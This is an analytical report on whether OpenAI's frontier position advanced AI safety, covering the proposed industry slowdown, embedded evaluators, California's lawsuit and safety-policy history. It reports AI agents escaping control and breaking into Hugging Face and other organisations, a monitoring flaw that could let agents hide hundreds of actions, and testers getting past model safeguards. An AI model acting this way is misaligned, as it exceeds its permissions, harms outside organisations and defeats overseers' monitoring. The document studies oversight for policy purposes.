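The idea of a slowdown for the whole industry did not come from OpenAI's leaders. Employees from across the industry wrote "Pacing the Frontier", and Siegler was already discussing the idea in August. On 12 September Dario Amodei took up the phrase in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps:

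1. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with "employee-like access".
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards.
3. Governments would eventually reach a global agreement on the pace of progress.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman replied publicly that the evaluators were a great idea and said "we will do the same". Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers took nine hours to agree.

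OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead on this issue, but the proposal still depended on OpenAI. OpenAI's breach was one of the incidents that had made people worry, and a plan to slow down the industry would have been hopeless if the company had refused to take part. A frontier developer has something like a veto over such agreements, and OpenAI would have had one even with the second- or third-best model.

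The episode does support the Charter more generally, since Amodei could offer to slow down only because he ran a company that was moving fast. An academic who wrote the same essay would have had nothing to slow down. But others had been asking for coordination before the breach. Siegler mentions that Hassabis, in an article published on 14 July, had proposed a body to set standards and test frontier models. That was two days before Hugging Face reported the break-in.

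Smaller companies were unhappy with the plan. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute in the United Arab Emirates that develops open models, told WKAR that the institute's best model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said a freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown was "not a neutral safety policy".

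They have a point about a freeze that applies to everyone, because it would preserve the leaders' advantage. A pause by OpenAI alone would give everyone else time to catch up, which is fairer to competitors but much harder for a company to sustain. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, as DNA researchers did at the 1975 Asilomar conference, but those researchers were not competing for customers.

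Distrust was another obstacle. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argued that most people want oversight of the industry but few trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. This is awkward for the Charter's argument because a leading company knows more than anyone about its models but also has more to gain from the rules it recommends, so people have reason to discount its advice.

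President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. These promises are voluntary, and none requires a company to slow down. The accord therefore resembles Amodei's first step but omits the step that would have burdened the companies most.

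### What the embedded assessors can see

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before Amodei proposed it. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The exercise began on the day OpenAI announced the breach, so it was probably planned earlier. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers' devices never left the building.

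The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers weren't allowed to reveal what it had redacted.

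The best outside account of the Hugging Face breach comes from a separate investigation, which was also short. Three researchers had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, the kind of system they were investigating. They described the agents as much less reliable than human researchers, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

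On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the fullest description of the terms.

| Assessor | What it studies | Access | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they can freely talk to |
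| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model saved during training, with records of what it did | Covers a single training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and results | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

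Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that hard tests do not provoke them into doing so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The last claim matters most if one of the others is false, because a company can survive a model that sometimes tries to deceive it if it finds out in time.

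Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for example from computer records. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. That is an improvement on the summer exercise, when METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions.

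The outside scrutiny is much less than Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. People inside a company, she said, "help you find your blind spots". Mowshowitz adds that none of the assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

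The three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in the autumn also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he said nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Some limits are reasonable, since Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking trade secrets to their rivals, and an evaluator who works with several companies could do that unintentionally. But OpenAI could have addressed this risk with confidentiality agreements and its own devices, as it did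 in the summer. The risk seems a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which of its staff an assessor may interview.

METR got less access than it wanted. In October it had publicly proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, in which outside researchers would have roughly the same access as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is "less expansive". Goodfire's independence is the least clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

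Even so, these outsiders can see more than ARC could when it tested GPT-4. The agreements are a real change in OpenAI's conduct, but they are not good evidence that OpenAI leads others, because the pledge behind them copied Anthropic's, and OpenAI itself linked the assessments to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI could still influence the field through its procedures, which it published in the hope of shaping common practice. If other companies adopt them, they will also adopt the short engagements and the lists of approved staff.

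### California sues

On the day OpenAI announced the assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the breach. He argued that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He claimed that the company had engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops models, and that its testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a whole community. Both claims rely on general laws that can apply to any business.

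In August, a group of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his own investigation in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena in October. He was one of the officials who had cleared the company's conversion the year before, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

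The most quoted allegation is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from what OpenAI told his office. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that reached a website it should not have could count as one incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

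The high number of incidents could partly reflect a thorough search, because OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July. If courts punished companies simply for the number of incidents they reported, other companies would have a reason not to look. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. If that is right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents OpenAI had reported to the state. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

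The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI detected the 20 September escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert. If the state's account is accurate, OpenAI failed to meet its own standard about a month after publishing it.

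Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the practices he considers unlawful. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the order would require proper monitoring and secure test environments. He also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he named, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the fines.

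CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major developer has found. OpenAI added that it had published detailed reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. Its claim about other developers is at least partly true, since Anthropic and Meta have both found their systems breaking into places they shouldn't have, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the breach that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

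### Influence through an accident

OpenAI could reasonably argue that its place at the frontier gave policymakers evidence they could not have got from an advocacy group or a university with a much weaker model. Before July, people who worried about AI escaping human control mostly had to cite experiments, such as GPT-4's exchange with the TaskRabbit worker. Afterwards they could cite an actual attack by AI agents on a company, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed within days.

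OpenAI also made the evidence more valuable by admitting that its agents were responsible, letting outside researchers investigate, and then asking Congress for mandatory rules. A company that cared only about its reputation might have said much less, but OpenAI could not have kept the whole affair quiet, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in first and later published its own reconstruction of the attack.

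The opposing view is that OpenAI got attention by causing the harm it had warned about. According to CBS News, Bonta noted that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings had not led it to test its own models safely. On this view, OpenAI deserves no more credit for leadership on safety than a chemical plant owner whose leak leads the government to tighten the rules, even if the owner cooperates with the investigators.

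This second view fits the events better. Most of what others did after July, from the state investigations to the lawsuit, aimed to control OpenAI and companies like it, and very little of it copied OpenAI's precautions. The Charter argued that a strong developer would have influence because others respected its knowledge and followed its example. In 2026 OpenAI's failure gave it more influence than its pauses did, and it would have had less influence from the failure if it had tested its models more carefully.

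The evidence also probably did not have to come from OpenAI. Anthropic's models had been breaking into other organisations since April, and OpenAI says that every major developer faces the problem. Without OpenAI, lawmakers might have learned about it later, and from a less dramatic case. They would still have needed some company at the frontier, but if fewer companies had been racing to build such agents, the warning might have been less necessary.

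The incidents that taught OpenAI this lesson also affected others. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

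## What organisations without the leading model achieved

In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents. Both organisations belong to a loose group of non-profits, public institutes and academics who try to make AI safer without building the most capable systems. This group is the closest available comparison for testing the Charter's claims. If it changed very little, OpenAI was probably right that advocacy needs to be backed by leading AI capabilities.

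The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and its rivals already existed when these organisations did their work, and some of their leaders had learned the subject at OpenAI. Most of the organisations also do technical work, so their successes are stronger evidence against the Charter's claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge than against its narrower claim that advocacy alone would be insufficient.

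### Who came up with frontier safety policies

The outsiders' biggest success is the frontier safety policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A developer that adopts one decides in advance which test results would show that a model had become too dangerous for its current safeguards, and what better safeguards it would need. The developer also promises to stop until it has those safeguards.

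The idea came mainly from ARC Evals, the team that tested GPT-4 and later became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help people make biological weapons. Before building it, the developer would need security good enough to stop terrorists from stealing the weights. Before letting anyone use it, including its own staff, the developer would also need restrictions that reliably keep the model from helping with weapons. Without that security, the developer would have to stop building models with such abilities.

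People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a policy like this. Development continues unless the dangerous abilities appear, and if they do, even a sceptic has a reason to stop. ARC Evals hoped to win over both those who wanted a moratorium and those who thought it was too early to worry. It also warned that voluntary promises were no substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach, although ARC Evals did not publish its own explanation until a week later. Anthropic was at the frontier at the time but did not lead it, because its best model, Claude 2, was generally weaker than GPT-4.

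OpenAI followed in stages. When it announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, it listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the risks the team would track, using ARC Evals' term for a model's ability to get resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to ARC Evals' post. It was more explicit in 2026, writing in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its approach draws on a proposal "first introduced by METR".

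The British government also asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the AI safety summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI promised the Preparedness Framework in its update for the summit, and Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. OpenAI may therefore have acted because the government asked, because ARC Evals had persuaded it, or because Anthropic had gone first. In each case, OpenAI would have been following someone else even though it had the best model.

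This was only partly an achievement by outsiders. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking, and Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, had both worked at OpenAI. The idea also grew out of a small community that included the developers. In May 2023 Shevlane, by then at DeepMind, had led a paper on testing models for extreme risks, and his co-authors included Christiano and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They proposed that developers use such tests to decide whether to train or release a model. ARC Evals turned this into a set of promises that companies could make, which did not require a frontier model. But it had learned how to run the tests on GPT-4 and Claude, with the developers' permission.

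### How the first two policies differed

OpenAI's and Anthropic's first policies share a basic structure but differ in most details, which suggests that OpenAI worked from the same idea and did not simply copy Anthropic's policy. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the levels biologists use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and defined only one higher level.

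| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks covered | Catastrophic misuse, such as weapons and hacking; self-replication | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy |
| Levels | ASL-1 to ASL-3, with ASL-4 to follow before any ASL-3 model | Low, medium, high and critical for each risk |
| When to test | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After every twofold increase in effective compute or a major breakthrough |
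| Condition for release | At ASL-3, expert attackers must fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model | Risk must be medium or lower once safeguards are in place |
| Condition for further training | Before ASL-3, security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to beat | Risk must be high or lower once safeguards are in place |
| Who has the last word | The board approves changes to the policy | The chief executive decides, and the board can overrule him |

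Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic tried to set its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous. If the danger starts at 60 units, the tests should give a warning from 10 units onwards. A model that passes at 9 units is tested again after a fourfold increase, at 36, and fails well short of 60. If the tests came only after every eightfold increase, the next would be at 72, which is too late. The margin helps only if the tests measure the right thing, and Anthropic admitted that the science of designing them was very young.

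OpenAI planned to test more often, but set no such margin. It also set a higher threshold for autonomy. A model would reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on a set of basic self-replication tasks in the laboratory, but it would reach OpenAI's critical level by replicating only if it survived and copied itself in the outside world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was pleased with the document overall, but the thresholds for the critical level, and for the high level of autonomy, seemed too high to him.

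Anthropic's promise to stop was stricter than OpenAI's. Anthropic would pause training if a model came close to ASL-3 before the required security was ready, and it specified what kinds of thieves that security had to keep out. OpenAI also promised tighter security at its "high" risk level, but it let its own security team decide what that meant, and it would restrict further development only when the risk was heading for "critical". But OpenAI's policy covered persuasion, and it gave the board the power to reverse decisions by the company's leaders, a month after an earlier board had tried and failed to dismiss Altman.

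### From three companies to twelve

By the middle of 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies. At a summit in Seoul that May, governments got 16 companies to agree to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

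Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published policies by December 2025, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, and that eight of them set conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

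OpenAI's claim that its framework "helped inspire" the Seoul commitments is probably true, since officials found it easier to ask for a document that two leading companies had already written. But Anthropic published its framework first, and both companies say the idea came from ARC Evals.

The promises proved easy to change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. It also moved autonomous replication, the focus of much of METR's work, and the undermining of safeguards into a list of topics for further research, so they no longer triggered required safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, though OpenAI said it would first publicly acknowledge any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

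In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had rejected that reasoning, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It later weakened its position too. Under the third version of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. METR had foreseen the problem in 2023, when it accepted that a cautious developer might have to keep going if reckless rivals did. But METR said the developer should first try everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and should tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

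Legislators have since made the practice harder to drop. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice has similar provisions. METR had hoped for this in 2023, when it described voluntary policies as preparation for later regulation. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both sets of rules. The framework covers "harmful manipulation" and loss of control, which returned a form of persuasion to OpenAI's official rules a year after the company had removed it. OpenAI can no longer leave the subject out, but it still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to deal with it by monitoring how people use a model after release.

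The Preparedness Framework also visibly affected OpenAI's own work in August 2026. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. It paused any work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Hugging Face breach three weeks earlier might have led OpenAI to do some of this anyway, but OpenAI had a threshold to check Astra against because of an idea it credits to a small non-profit.

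### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit in San Francisco that does research and advocacy. On 30 May 2023 it published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed, and most newspapers put the company heads in their headlines.

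Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no laboratory paused.

This looks like good evidence that laboratory heads' signatures matter. A professor who warns about AI may be wrong about what companies can build, but a chief executive who says his own product might help to kill everyone is harder to dismiss. However, the two texts also asked for very different things. The letter called for a costly pause. The Center for AI Safety gave up any specific request in its statement, which is probably why the company heads could sign it.

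The statement made it more respectable for politicians to talk about extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. Its effect on policy is harder to establish. Britain announced the Bletchley summit about a week after the statement, but Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before it, so they may already have persuaded him without the non-profit's help.

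The Center's lobbying arm then co-sponsored SB 1047. This was closer to pure advocacy. Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, a much weaker successor, became law. A supporter of the Charter could say it passed because Anthropic, a frontier developer, backed it, but the bill's weakness may explain both its passage and Anthropic's support. The advocates started the process that led to a law, but they couldn't get the version they wanted.

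The Center has also done technical work that developers use. In 2024 it helped create WMDP, a public test of more than 3,600 questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks. xAI adopted the test in its safety policy. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI, so personal access probably helped, but a company can use a public test without a relationship with its makers.

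### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, far more than most AI safety non-profits have. It used some of the money to hire researchers from frontier laboratories, including Geoffrey Irving. It has no frontier model, and developers decide whether to let it test theirs.

Some of the UK AI Safety Institute's work hardly depends on the leading AI companies. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which other institutes and companies now use. That month it also reported that five language models, which it did not name, were all highly vulnerable to simple tricks for bypassing their safeguards. Anyone with access to the models and enough skilled people could have run the same tests.

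The institute's reports on weaknesses in unreleased safeguards, however, relied on access from OpenAI. The company provided early versions of its safeguards, models that did not refuse harmful requests, and some of its monitors' private reasoning, so testers could see which layer of protection had stopped an attack and then try to get past it. An outsider attacking the finished product sees only a refusal, so the same work would take much longer and might miss weaknesses altogether.

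In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. But getting past one model's biological safeguards had taken about 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of a model released six months earlier. The testers' reports to developers probably contributed to improvements like this. Nobody can say how much, because the companies were also finding and fixing weaknesses themselves.

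The institute has also influenced how developers argue that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the new processes that slow down the company's releases. Irving and his colleagues had been promoting safety cases for AI since 2024, and engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries had already used them for decades. If other developers adopt safety cases now, OpenAI will deserve some credit for trying them on frontier models, but not for the idea.

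### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned Bengio to lead a review of the scientific evidence on AI risk, somewhat like the reports climate scientists write for the United Nations. His team published an interim version before the Seoul summit and the first full report in January 2025. Almost 100 experts worked on the full report, with advisers from 30 countries, and it makes no policy recommendations.

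That makes its influence hard to trace. The experts whose advice shaped SB 53 cited it, but they had many other sources. Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, and he may have influenced the code more as a drafter than through his report. Tech Monitor quoted him as calling the Seoul commitments an important step but saying they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The report probably helped most by giving officials from countries with no AI industry a common account of the evidence, one that no company had written.

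But companies had supplied a good deal of that evidence. Shortly after the team finished the January 2025 edition, OpenAI announced early results for o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and science, so Bengio added a note saying that the risks might be greater than the main text suggested. His team couldn't test the model and relied on what OpenAI chose to announce. Independent scientists can compare and criticise such results, but they can't report on a model that its developer hasn't disclosed.

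### Whether a cautious developer had to be at the frontier

Anthropic has argued for having a cautious developer at the frontier, writing in a footnote to its 2023 announcement that working with frontier models is "an essential ingredient" in developing new ways to reduce AI risk. The history of safety policies supports this argument better than a company's description of its own experience does. ARC Evals could write a proposal, but it needed a developer to adopt it first. If every frontier developer had rejected the idea in 2023, governments would have had no working example to show the companies at Seoul, and legislators would have had to invent one.

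This argument doesn't require the cautious developer to be in the lead, though, because Anthropic wasn't, and it doesn't require that developer to be OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Google DeepMind would probably still have been at the frontier. Its head signed the extinction statement, and its researchers were working on tests for dangerous capabilities before OpenAI had a policy. It might have adopted ARC Evals' proposal later or in a weaker form. Anthropic complicates this counterfactual, because it might never have existed if its founders had not first worked at OpenAI.

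Once somebody had gone first, less cautious companies followed. Few people would call Meta or xAI leaders in AI safety, but both published policies after governments asked for them. This stage needed only the cooperation of whoever was at the frontier, which a government can require. American drug regulators, for example, can examine a new medicine without owning a successful drug company. They gained the power to require evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people.

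When outside testing is voluntary, the companies most willing to allow it are likely to be the more careful ones, so testers may learn least about the models that most need testing. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic gave Britain's institute complete access, it would still know nothing about an unreleased model from a company that refused. Neither SB 53 nor any British law gives an outside body the right to test a model before release.

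## How long OpenAI's leads lasted and what a short lead is worth

When no outside body can hold back a dangerous model, its release depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. A company far ahead of its rivals loses much less by waiting than one they are about to overtake. OpenAI has had the best publicly available model for most of the time since March 2023, but only GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year.

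### Who held first place

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI used the index to identify the most capable released model at any time. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, the top model changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

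The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but the new leading model often came from the same company as the old one. In a later Epoch AI table of record-setting models, eight of the 17 changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. The count below is therefore by company, and it runs from GPT-4's release to 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

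| Company | Days in each period of first place | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 352 + 72 + 194 + 216 + 180 | 1,014 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 40 + 84 + 86 | 210 | 16.5% |
| Google | 22 + 23 | 45 | 3.5% |

OpenAI therefore held first place on 1,014 of 1,269 days. Without GPT-4's long lead, its share is still 72%.

The margins were often tiny. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points on an index where GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests, which can change the order. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when Epoch published its analysis of GPT-4's lead, but Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead in the later table. If the earlier order is right and no other rival passed GPT-5.5 Pro that summer, OpenAI's share rises to 87%.

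### From points to weeks

The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 2-point lead equals about 52 days of progress. OpenAI had a lead of that size over Google in December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI found that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, so before then a 2-point lead would have equaled about three months.

Rivals improve in jumps, whenever they release a new model, but this conversion assumes that they improve smoothly. Epoch's table lets us compare the estimate with what happened.

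| OpenAI model | Points ahead of the best rival at release | Estimated lead | Time until a rival released a higher-scoring model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1, December 2024 | 7.5 | 196 days | 98 days |
| o3, April 2025 | 2.4 | 63 days | 216 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.1 | 81 days | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 2.0 | 52 days | 126 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 3.6 | 93 days | 96 days |
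| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 5.8 | 151 days | 47 days |

The estimate was about right for GPT-5.4 Pro, far too low for o3 and far too high for GPT-5.5 Pro. A company that used its margin to plan a safety delay could easily have been wrong by several months.

Other companies took a median of 103 days to release something better than each of the 13 OpenAI models that took first place between March 2023 and April 2026. That is about twice the seven-week figure, because OpenAI often replaced its own model before anyone else could. It is also the better measure of how long OpenAI could wait before a competitor overtook it. But it counts near-ties as leads. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro after only 56 days.

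### What release dates hide

All these figures compare released models. A company that looks three months behind may have an equally good model that it is still testing. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but not released it to the public, so OpenAI's 5.8-point margin that month was partly due to Anthropic's caution.

Governments can also affect release dates. Hashim (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June the White House blocked the deployment of Fable over hacking risks, and later that month told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet. Because of the block, most customers may not have been able to use Fable 5 on 9 June, the release date Epoch gives.

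Which model ranks first also depends on the test. In September, GPT-6 Astra only tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a rival index from Artificial Analysis. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI is plainly at the frontier, but it is much harder to show that it leads at any given moment.

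### A three-month delay

Suppose a developer has finished a model and wants three more months to make it safer, while its rivals carry on.

A developer that waits 13 weeks to release a model uses a quarter of a twelve-month lead, about what GPT-4 had, and still has about nine months in first place. If its lead is only seven weeks, about what GPT-5.5 Pro had, a rival matches the model six weeks before its release, and the developer never leads with it. If the best rival keeps improving at 14 points a year, it will be about 1.6 points ahead when the developer releases its model.

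The delay also does less for everyone else when the lead is short. If the danger is that criminals will use the model, the delay protects the public for only seven of the 13 weeks, because criminals can use the rival's model for the other six unless it has good safeguards.

However, a company can lose first place and still be at the frontier. At the current pace, a three-month delay amounts to 3.5 points. In early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was 4 points behind the best model, and few people would have said that Anthropic had left the frontier. Under the Charter, OpenAI only has to be "on the cutting edge", so it could probably delay once by three months and still meet that standard, even if it started with no lead.

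Repeated delays put a developer's lead at greater risk. If the developer keeps training its next model while it makes the current one safer, it stays about three months behind. If it stops all training each time, the delays add up, and after four of them it is a year behind, which is more than the average gap between Chinese developers and the best American models.

GPT-4 gave OpenAI its best chance to delay a release. In hindsight, OpenAI could have waited the further six months that its forecasters had considered and still led for about five and a half months, though it couldn't have known this in March 2023. This estimate assumes that rivals would have moved at the same speed. Seeing GPT-4 probably made them hurry, so OpenAI's lead after a delay would probably have been longer than this.

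OpenAI can also cut short another company's delay. While Anthropic was holding back Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 was similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users, but the institute's experts found a way round those safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

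Anthropic's delay still seems to have helped. The company had given Mythos to partners so that they could find and fix security flaws before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Other AI tools may have found some of them, but even a few weeks can be useful if defenders have specific work to do in that time.

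### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how a lead affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

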